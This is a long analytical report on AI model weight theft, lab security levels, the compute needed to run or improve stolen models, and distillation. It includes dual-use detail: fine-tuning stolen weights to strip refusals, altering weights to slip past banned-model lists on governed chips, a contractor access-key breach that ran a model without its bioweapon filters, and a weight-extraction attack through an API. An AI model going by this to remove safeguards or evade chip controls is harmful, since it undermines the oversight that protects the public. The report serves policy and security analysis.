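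An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the move to SL2+ but says the policy still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), which covers misuse as well as theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced ASL-3, including stronger protection for weights, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protections in February 2026, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections. Sonnet 4 might therefore have been an easier target for a thief who didn't need the best model.

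In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, an earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones.

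Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched ambitious research projects on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers. Google likewise says that the whole field would have to adopt SL4. Neither company, then, firmly commits in its policy to withstanding ordinary operations by leading state agencies regardless of what competitors do. A capable state that made theft a priority would probably have a good chance of success, though this judgement is based on the companies' stated aims and RAND's levels, not on any test of their defences.

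Laboratories' practice may fall short of even the modest targets. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this was becoming less common. A laboratory that allows this does not meet RAND's requirements for SL2, which include storing weights only on servers.

### Leaks, stolen secrets and stolen weights

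According to RAND, the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. Meta had shared the weights of its Llama model with approved researchers, and in March 2023 someone posted them online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model that approached GPT-4's performance. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so no one had to break into its systems to leak them.

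A public leak matters for governed chips because it lowers A, the cost of the alternative, for everyone at once, whereas a theft by an intelligence agency gives the model to one state. After a leak, A is little more than the cost of a download and the hardware to run the model, even for a group that could never have carried out an OC2 attack. Stronger tamper resistance would then matter for attackers who want nothing better than the leaked model only if they needed governed chips to run it.

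Using a model without authorisation is a different kind of breach from stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic learned of in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key, and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable at the time, which was open to them for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not take any weights, which would have let them keep the model after Anthropic closed their access.

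Thefts of trade secrets are easier to find in the public record. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files could help a rival build a system for training models, but they did not contain a finished model. RAND also cites earlier hacks in which intruders took trade secrets from Google and source code from Microsoft.

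Stolen research can let a thief do more with the same computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Someone who steals two years' worth of such improvements would still have to train a model, but could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing. Like any better algorithm, the stolen research lowers n and so raises the ceiling. Research secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a thief can learn one from a conversation.

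None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's closed weights by an outside attacker, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before being found. A state that stole weights would also have good reason to keep quiet, because announcing the theft would prompt the laboratory to improve its security before the next model.

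## How much computing power does a thief still need?

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to train the model, but still needs chips to run it and perhaps more to improve it. This remaining need is the residual compute, and it depends on what the thief wants to do. Eight chips are enough to serve a small team, while serving a whole country can take more chips than training did.

### What theft saves

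Before a company starts the final training run, which produces the model it releases, it tries out ideas in smaller runs, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much three developers spent on each part of this work.

| Developer | Period | Research and development (R&D) compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
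|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The MiniMax share is the least certain, because about 40% of the company's training total is a rough estimate for one video model. Excluding that model's family, the share falls to about 12%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computing than of the spending measured here.

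Theft doesn't save every thief the whole R&D budget. Part of that budget pays for other models and for research that is only useful later. A rival close behind the leaders could also skip many experiments without stealing a model, by copying ideas that already work. Denain and Wu found weak evidence of this. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs, as one would expect of a company that needs fewer experiments, but Z.ai doesn't. A criminal group with no researchers saves far more by stealing a model than a close rival does, because it could not have trained one itself.

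The final training run alone takes a lot of chips. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, and Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of that speed in the main stage of training. At 25%, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours, or 47,000 H100s working for 100 days. Nvidia's newer GB300 has about 2.5 times the raw speed, so roughly 19,000 of them would be enough. If the final run used 9.6% of all R&D compute, as at OpenAI, the same 19,000 chips would need almost three years to do all the R&D.

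### Holding one copy

The previous section's model has one trillion weights and takes up one terabyte. To run at a useful speed, it has to fit entirely in the chips' own fast memory. The chips also need working memory, mainly to store what the model has computed so far about each conversation, so running more conversations at once takes more memory. AI servers usually hold eight chips.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips that hold the weights | Chips in whole servers | Left for working memory |
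|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 16 | 280 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 6 | 8 | 536 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 4 | 8 | 1,304 GB |

The last column matters in practice. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from a benchmarking project at the research centre imec, describes an attempt to run Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose published weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of memory between them, which left no room for working memory, so the testers had to use eight B300s.

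A thief can also shrink the model by storing each weight in less space. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it stores each one in only half a byte. At that rate, the one-trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes and just fits on two B300s.

### From a small team to a whole country

A small team needs little more than the minimum. The eight B300s in aistack's test ran 16 coding sessions at once, but the median task took 38 minutes, roughly eight times as long as with the commercial Claude service used for comparison.

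Estimates for larger groups depend on how many sessions each chip can run at a tolerable speed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this by replaying the work of real coding agents, which send the model an average of about 27,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per request. The trade site Forkast reports that GB300 chips in racks of 72 ran 91,507 agents per megawatt on this test, at 20 tokens per second per agent. If each chip and its share of the rack draw 2 kilowatts, a megawatt powers 500 chips, and each chip runs about 183 agents.

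That figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model with published weights, and it may be somewhat optimistic. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a separate test in which eight B300s served 512 sessions of the same model, or 64 per chip. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips in the larger GB300 racks have about 1.9 times the capacity, which would mean about 122 sessions per chip.

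A stolen frontier model would probably need far more hardware per agent than DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 to 2027. The agents could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees if they used DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees if they used today's most capable models. By that comparison, a top model needs 11 to 57 times as many chips per agent, and one GB300 would run only about 3 to 16 agents.

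| Use of the stolen model | Sessions at once | GB300s if it runs as efficiently as DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300s if it is as demanding as today's top models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Large group of agents | 10,000 | 55 | 620–3,100 |
| Chatbot with 100 million daily users | 1.2 million | 6,300 | 72,000–360,000 |
| An agent for each of 10 million workers | 10 million | 55,000 | 620,000–3.1 million |

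The chatbot row assumes that each user asks ten questions a day and gets a 1,000-token reply to each. At 20 tokens per second a reply takes 50 seconds, so on average about 580,000 replies are in progress at once, and the table doubles this for busy hours. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models ordinary requests with only 8,000 tokens of input, which would reduce the number of chips needed, but it also assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, which would increase it. The table's figures are accurate only to within a factor of several, but the rows differ by much more than that.

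The number of chips needed also depends heavily on their type. Nexithon Technologies reports Epoch AI's estimate that a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, although its raw speed is only 2.5 times as high. The 10,000 agents that need 55 GB300s would therefore need nearly 1,400 H100s, and a top model would need at least 15,000. Any new control built into chips will leave older ones ungoverned. A thief with modest needs could use those older chips, but a country trying to serve its whole population would find that much harder.

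China could steal a top model and still be short of chips to run it. According to Epoch AI, the world had 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of its total AI computing speed. The total was therefore equivalent to about 8.5 million such chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at about 10%, which would be equivalent to 850,000 of them. But if China's chips resemble the H100, they do only about a tenth as much agent work as a GB300 for the same raw speed, so for that work they would be equivalent to about 85,000 GB300s. A chatbot for 100 million people based on the stolen model could need nearly all of that capacity, or several times as much.

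### Running stolen weights on governed chips

Whether the thief has to unlock any of these chips depends on the rule the chips enforce. Suppose the rule allows fast links only within fixed groups of 72 chips. A group of 72 GB300s has about 20 terabytes of memory, enough for many copies of the one-terabyte model. Each request needs only one copy, so the thief can run a thousand groups side by side without fast links between them. The thief does not have to tamper with any chips, and the ceiling formula applies in its simplest form.

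Much smaller groups would get in the thief's way, but they would also hinder every lawful customer with a large model.

Another kind of training rule relies on software that detects training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would not stop a thief who runs the model without training it.

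If a rule locks the whole chip, the chip stops both training and running models when its licence runs out. Under one scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance, so a thief would need about 100 locked chips to do the work of one licensed chip. The thief therefore needs unlocked chips as well as the stolen model, and has to break the lock, find enough ungoverned chips or get a licence.

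Getting a licence may be the easiest of these. Most proposed licences depend on who owns the chip or where it is, so a company with valid licences could load stolen weights onto its own chips. To prevent this, the chip would have to check which model it is running. A list of banned models would be easy to evade, since a tiny change to the weights gives the file a new digital fingerprint. A list of approved models would be harder to evade, but somebody would have to approve every model anyone wanted to run. Ansari describes a proposed chip design that could verify the conditions under which a model runs, though it still needs research and development.

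### A snapshot of a moving frontier

Stolen weights don't improve when the developer releases a better model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, roughly shows how fast they fall behind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as Bogaart and colleagues report. A thief who took Gemini 3 Pro at release would have been 20 points behind within a year. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before.

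How much this matters depends on the thief's goal. A company that sells access to a stolen model loses customers when rivals offer something better. A group that wants help with a biological weapon needs a model good enough for the job, and the model doesn't get worse at it with age. Cyberattacks are in between, because the stolen model keeps its skills while defenders use newer models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit.

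Free models also reduce the value of a stolen one. Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, attack six versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on its own for about $1,000 each, so a thief would not need a stolen model for that task. If Chinese developers stay about seven months behind the US frontier and keep publishing their weights, a stolen frontier model will be better than the free ones for only about that long. To keep that lead, the thief then has to steal again or improve the model. Models that a laboratory keeps for its own use may stay ahead for longer.

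*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower AI progress in the United States would also slow China, because the models and algorithms it could steal from US companies would be worse. That seems right, but each stolen model would stay close to the frontier for longer.

### Improving the stolen model

Fine-tuning takes the least computing power of any way to improve a stolen model. A thief might use it to remove the model's refusals or teach it a specialist subject. The least demanding methods train a small add-on without changing the original weights, which takes few more chips than running the model. Adjusting every weight takes more memory, because a common method stores about 16 bytes per weight during training. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, which would still fit on one rack of 72 GB300s.

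Fine-tuning is also a way to avoid rules that apply only above a set amount of training. Ansari lists it among the known loopholes in such thresholds, along with enlarging an existing model and letting a model compute for longer on each answer. All three start from an already trained model, so stolen weights make each more useful.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model much more, but it also takes more computing power. Most of that power goes into generating attempts to be scored, so Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5–20% of their top speed in this stage. A thief also needs suitable tasks and reliable ways to score the attempts, which don't come with the weights.

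A limit on the speed of links between groups of chips would slow this kind of training but might not stop it. Each group can generate attempts by itself, then exchange results and updated weights with the others. One proposal would limit these links to 1 gigabyte per second, so sending a full copy of a one-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes. That is far too slow for ordinary large-scale training, but a patient thief could update the copies every few hours.

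Catching up with the next generation of models is a much bigger job. It may require a new training run with better data and algorithms, which a thief with only the weights doesn't have. The thief then needs researchers and experiments, and so has most of an ordinary AI developer's costs.

### The stolen model as a research tool

A thief with a research programme can also use the stolen model to do AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. By the estimate above, 1,000 agents based on a top model would need about 60 to 310 GB300s. That is little computing power compared with training, but testing the agents' ideas requires additional chips.

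Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress in AI software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a stolen model quadruples a laboratory's research labour while its number of chips for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If the laboratory also gets four times as many chips, progress speeds up fourfold. The extra labour makes each additional chip about 2.1 times as valuable, so if chip prices and the value of progress don't change, the laboratory would want four times as many chips as before.

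The exponents are uncertain, but the conclusion holds as long as labour and compute make each other more productive. Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to Anthropic. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli estimates less than 50% after accounting for the extra compute that AI help gave Anthropic a reason to buy, and concludes that this favours regulations that restrict R&D compute. It is also a reason to expect a state that stole a frontier model for its own laboratories to try harder to get chips.

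### When theft replaces unlocked chips

An attacker who trains a frontier model also has to run it afterwards, and can use the same chips for both. They therefore need either the roughly 19,000 GB300s for the final training run or the number needed to serve the model's users, whichever is larger. If they steal the model instead, they need only enough chips to serve its users.

An attacker who wants to run 10,000 agents on a top model needs 19,000 chips to train the model, but only 620 to 3,100 to run a stolen copy. The saving in chips disappears at around 60,000 to 300,000 simultaneous agents, when serving the model takes as many chips as training it. Above that, theft still saves months of training and research but doesn't reduce the number of chips the attacker needs. This threshold may be rising. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run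 agents grew much faster than its raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times.

Theft is therefore a good substitute for unlocked chips when the attacker has a limited task, such as breaking into a few networks. It is even better if the rules only restrict training, since the thief then needs no unlocked chips. It is a weaker substitute for a company or state that wants to serve millions of people or overtake the frontier. If that company or state has locked chips, a stolen model makes unlocking each one more valuable. In a hypothetical example, if an unlocked chip earns $5,000 a year running a company's own mediocre model and $15,000 running a stolen one, the theft adds $30,000 over three years to what the company would pay to unlock that chip.

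## How does distillation work, and which computation does it replace?

Distilling a model, unlike stealing one, still requires training a model (the student), but the training can use the outputs of a better model (the teacher). How much computing power this saves depends on which outputs the teacher's provider lets outsiders see and which stage of training uses them.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

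A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually more than 100,000, and then picks one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a small model, the student, to reproduce all the probabilities of a large model, the teacher, including those of the wrong answers. Their models classified images and speech, so the probabilities were for classes instead of tokens. In their example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A student that copies these small probabilities learns which classes the teacher treats as similar.

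A model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each token i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. If pᵢ are the teacher's probabilities and qᵢ the student's, both at the same temperature, the distillation loss for one token is

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. When the correct answer is known, Hinton and colleagues add a second loss, −log q for that answer at temperature 1, with a considerably lower weight than the distillation loss. They also multiply the distillation loss by T², because a high temperature would otherwise give it too little influence.

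Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The last two columns show how training at temperature 1 raises or lowers the student's raw scores.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from matching the teacher | Push from training on the word "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 70% | 50% | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| sofa | 29% | 20% | +0.09 | −0.20 |
| carrot | 1% | 30% | −0.29 | −0.30 |

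The student's loss is 0.96, and it would fall to 0.65 if the student matched the teacher exactly. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probability for "carrot" would rise from 1% to about 7%, so the student would learn more from that probability.

The last column shows what happens if the student's developer sees only the word that the teacher wrote. Training then makes "sofa" less likely, although the teacher would choose it 29% of the time. This evens out over many samples, because the teacher will sometimes write "sofa". As Thinking Machines, a US AI company, explains in *On-Policy Distillation*, sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. But it takes hundreds of samples to estimate what one list of probabilities would show immediately, and a developer who pays for each answer will rarely buy hundreds of answers to the same question.

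Hinton and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors when trained normally and 74 when also trained to match a large network's output probabilities. The large network made 67. They then removed every 3 from the distillation data. After a simple correction for how rarely the small network answered "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

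### What outsiders can see

A developer that distils its own model has all these probabilities, but an outsider usually doesn't. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) lists two requirements for matching probabilities: the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token, and a tokenizer (the scheme that divides text into tokens) that both models share. Developers of the strongest closed models usually provide neither.

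Some interfaces do provide a few probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned log probabilities for up to five likely tokens at each position, and a documentation page for one of OpenAI's software libraries, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, gives a limit of 20. Twenty tokens out of 100,000 may be enough, because the few most likely tokens usually have nearly all the probability. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes training with the probabilities of only 16 tokens per position.

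A bigger obstacle is that newer models may not return log-probabilities at all. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI customers reported that some GPT-5 models returned a few with reasoning turned off, while others produced the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Providers also have a security reason to restrict log-probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that extracts information about a closed model's weights through its ordinary interface. The attack costs a tenth as much if users can both see log-probabilities and adjust the model's raw scores.

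Outsiders therefore collect the teacher's text and train the student to reproduce it token by token. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant way to distil closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name, because the original method isn't possible through these interfaces. Most people now call both methods distillation.

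Text also mixes the teacher's decisions with its style. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, having to learn the teacher's phrasing as well as its choices puts a small student at a significant disadvantage.

### Four uses of a teacher's text

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to use a teacher model: to write training data, to show its reasoning, to clean existing data and to grade the student model's work. The first three provide data for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good answers. Grading is used in reinforcement learning.

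The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* broadly defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model helped to generate. Using it saves the work of people who would otherwise write the examples. Lambert says the Allen Institute's openly published model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. At 1,000 tokens an hour each, 10,000 people would need about a year to write that much.

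Buying synthetic data from a provider also saves the computing power needed to generate it, which can be large. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing behind Olmo 3. Generating its synthetic data took 4.9 million AMD chip-hours. The AMD chips are slower than H100s and use about a third of the power, but by the study's estimates, generating the data still used slightly more electricity than all the final training runs combined.

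Reasoning traces are the steps a model writes down before its final answer. Training a student on them saves more work than training it on ordinary answers, because they show how to reach the answer. The teacher's developer may have used a great deal of computing power on reinforcement learning before the model found those steps, and a student can imitate them without repeating the search. The traces also replace full solutions that experts would otherwise have to write. Many US developers therefore hide the reasoning, though CNAS reports that outsiders can still sometimes extract it. Lambert argues in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

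To clean data, the teacher searches the developer's existing data for duplicates, errors and low-quality text. This replaces human reviewers and the computing power needed to run a large model over all that text. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this rather benign kind, in which a model processes many tokens to produce a few good ones. If a teacher processes ten solutions of 10,000 tokens each and keeps one, the student trains on a tenth of those tokens.

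Using an outside model as a grader saves the most when the work is hard to check. CNAS contrasts a simple sum, which needs no capable grader, with converting a whole codebase into another programming language. For the conversion, a good grader replaces either expert programmers or a large model on the developer's own chips. For easily checked tasks, it saves almost nothing. In the first reinforcement learning stage of two Cantonese-language models, for example, computing the rewards took only about 0.1% of the time, according to figures in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026).

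The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, adds that a distiller can ask the teacher to explain its grades and use the explanations as training data. Lambert doubts that grading by the strongest models matters much in practice. He says model graders are messy and Chinese developers could not afford to use a model like Claude Fable as a grader.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

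A student trained only to imitate the teacher's text is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. It may make an early error that the teacher would never make, and then face a situation its training data didn't cover. Thinking Machines warns that such errors compound over long answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the student trains on its own attempts, but it usually gives only one score per attempt, which doesn't show where the mistake was.

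On-policy distillation gives the student a score for every token of its own attempt:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
3. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

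In the three-word example, the student would score −3.4 for writing "carrot", +0.34 for "mat" and +0.37 for "sofa". Training tries to minimise the average of these scores with the sign reversed, which is known in mathematics as the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σᵢ qᵢ (log qᵢ − log pᵢ)

It is 0.78 here and would be zero if the student matched the teacher.

In on-policy distillation, an attempt of 10,000 tokens produces 10,000 scores, while in reinforcement learning it may produce one. The student therefore needs far fewer attempts. The teacher can also score a whole answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing it token by token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares the two methods from the same starting point. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 and produced better results.

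In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a copy that hadn't had this training. The copy caught up using 50 to 100 times less computing power than the reinforcement learning had. Thinking Machines explains that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to search for good strategies, while a student only has to learn the ones the search found. Reinforcement learning was still necessary, because the teacher had to go through it first.

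On-policy distillation still leaves most of the computation to the student's developer. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a version that uses three scoring models with one that uses a single teacher. The extra models increased the time per training step by only 20%, because generating the student's attempts took up most of each step.

The method also requires more access than outsiders normally have. The teacher must return probabilities for text the student wrote, but ordinary interfaces return probabilities only for the teacher's own text, if they return any. OpenAI once offered two options that together could return probabilities for text the user supplied, but in 2023 it stopped customers from combining them.

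Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that need only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) trains an extra model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student gets a higher reward the more its answers resemble the teacher's. Other methods surveyed in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ask the teacher for written scores or use it to create a marking scheme for each question. All of these methods require the student to generate its own answers, and the first also requires training and running the discriminator.

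AI developers mostly use on-policy distillation with their own teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that many now train separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distil them into one model. The specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models built this way. *MOPD* (2026) reports that training is much more stable when the teachers and student have the same origin, so another developer's model might work less well as a teacher, even with full access to it.

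Anyone who has a model's weights can compute all its output probabilities. A thief could therefore use a stolen model as an on-policy teacher, which customers who pay for access to the model normally can't do. The thief would have to run the teacher on their own chips, whereas a customer's teacher runs on the provider's.

### The compute account, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is a useful case because Morrison and colleagues measured each stage separately, including experiments and failed runs. The figures below are total H100-hours for the whole family of 7-billion- and 32-billion-weight models, excluding the generation of synthetic data. Mid-training is further training on selected material, and preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

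| Stage | Final runs | All runs, including experiments | What a teacher can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285,000 | 4,074,000 | Some of the text, but not the training |
| Mid-training | 62,000 | 2,481,000 | Writing and cleaning specialist data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 300,000 | Writing the example answers |
| Preference optimisation | 2,000 | 67,000 | Writing and comparing answers |
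| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,413,000 | Grading, and part of the search for strategies |
| Total | 1,485,000 | 8,335,000 | |

Distillation does little to reduce pre-training, which accounts for 87% of the compute in the final runs. The student model still has to process every token itself, whoever wrote it. Outsiders also can't easily buy enough model-written text for pre-training. Lambert estimates that the largest distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 yielded 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in total. Pre-training each Olmo 3 model took about 6 trillion tokens, or 15 to 40 times as many.

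An attacker can skip pre-training by downloading a model with published weights. DeepSeek did this for its small R1 models, which it made by fine-tuning published Qwen and Llama models on reasoning generated by its large R1 model. Distillation supplied the reasoning, but the saving on pre-training came from the published weights.

Supervised fine-tuning takes little computing power once the data exists. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers tried four versions, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 9,200 chip-hours per version, or around $18,000 at the report's price of $2 per chip-hour. Using a teacher model at this stage saves nearly all the work of producing the examples, but almost none of the training.

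Reinforcement learning takes much more computation. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, it took about 96,000 chip-hours, ten times as many as one fine-tuning run. Generating attempted answers used most of the electricity, and the chips that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for those answers. Reinforcement learning makes up an even larger share of the computation for developers who start from someone else's base model. According to *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning with checkable answers took 1,697 chip-hours, while further pre-training, fine-tuning and preference optimisation took 327 combined.

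Distillation can still shorten reinforcement learning indirectly, because a student that has already imitated good reasoning solves more of the practice problems and wastes fewer attempts. CNAS describes this as a cycle in which better fine-tuning improves reinforcement learning, whose results can improve the next model's pre-training data. No public measurement isolates how much computing this saves when the teacher is a closed frontier model.

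Experiments accounted for 82% of Olmo 3's compute, and more than 91% in every stage after pre-training. A good teacher model can make some of these experiments unnecessary, because its answers already show what successful reasoning looks like. But developers also have to run new experiments to find the right teacher, since a strong model's outputs don't always improve the student. Lambert says the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model.

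### Whose chips do the work

CNAS argues that distillation spares Chinese developers' scarce computing power because the teacher runs on US infrastructure. Lambert agrees that buying a model's answers is a way to get more computing without buying chips, and says it is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of them. But he argues that distillation is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating attempts that "can't be generations from another model".

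They mostly describe different stages. A provider's chips can generate synthetic data, clean it and grade answers, but the student has to generate its own attempts. If the developer used another model's attempts instead, the student would again be training on the teacher's text.

Generating synthetic data took about a sixth of the Olmo 3 project's electricity, including experiments. If the chips that generated attempts during reinforcement learning drew as much power in experiments as in the final runs, they used a little over half as much electricity as data generation did. These rough figures support CNAS's claim that a developer can move a substantial amount of work to someone else's chips, but about five-sixths of the electricity would still go into work on the developer's own chips. The share moved could be larger with a bigger teacher, since generating the same data would take more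 computing, or smaller for a developer that does much more reinforcement learning than the Allen Institute did.

Rules built into the attacker's chips don't restrict the work done on the provider's chips. Tamper resistance therefore matters only for the work left to the attacker's chips, which varies greatly with the attacker's goal. Suppose an attacker downloads a base model with 32 billion weights, has already collected the teacher's text, and follows a published recipe that works the first time. At Olmo 3's rates, fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning would take about 106,000 H100-hours, which 64 H100s could finish in ten weeks. If the attacker had to develop the recipe and needed as many experiments as the Allen Institute did, the total would be about 13 times as high. That would take 1,000 H100s about eight weeks. Petrie's off-switch design aims to protect 10,000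 chips, ten times that number.

An attacker who wants a student as large as a frontier model, and has no suitable base model to download, must also pre-train it. This still takes thousands of chips with fast links between them, however good the teacher is.

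## What are DeepSeek and other Chinese developers said to have done?

Three US AI companies and several parts of the US government have accused Chinese developers of adversarial distillation, meaning distillation through access that the provider forbids or that the buyer obtained by deception. The accusers name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Most of the evidence is in the accusers' private records, so outsiders can check little of it. The rest comes from papers and patents that Chinese researchers published.

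### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with published weights, in January 2025. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives approximate figures that put R1 about three points behind the best US model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US lead had been about 26 points in September 2023. R1 also looked remarkably cheap, because DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost $5.6 million.

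Later that month, Bloomberg News reported that OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, were investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had collected large amounts of output from OpenAI's models without permission. Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly noticed the activity in autumn 2024. OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation shortly after R1's release, according to a later Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Even if people linked to DeepSeek did collect the output, DeepSeek may not have trained R1 on it.

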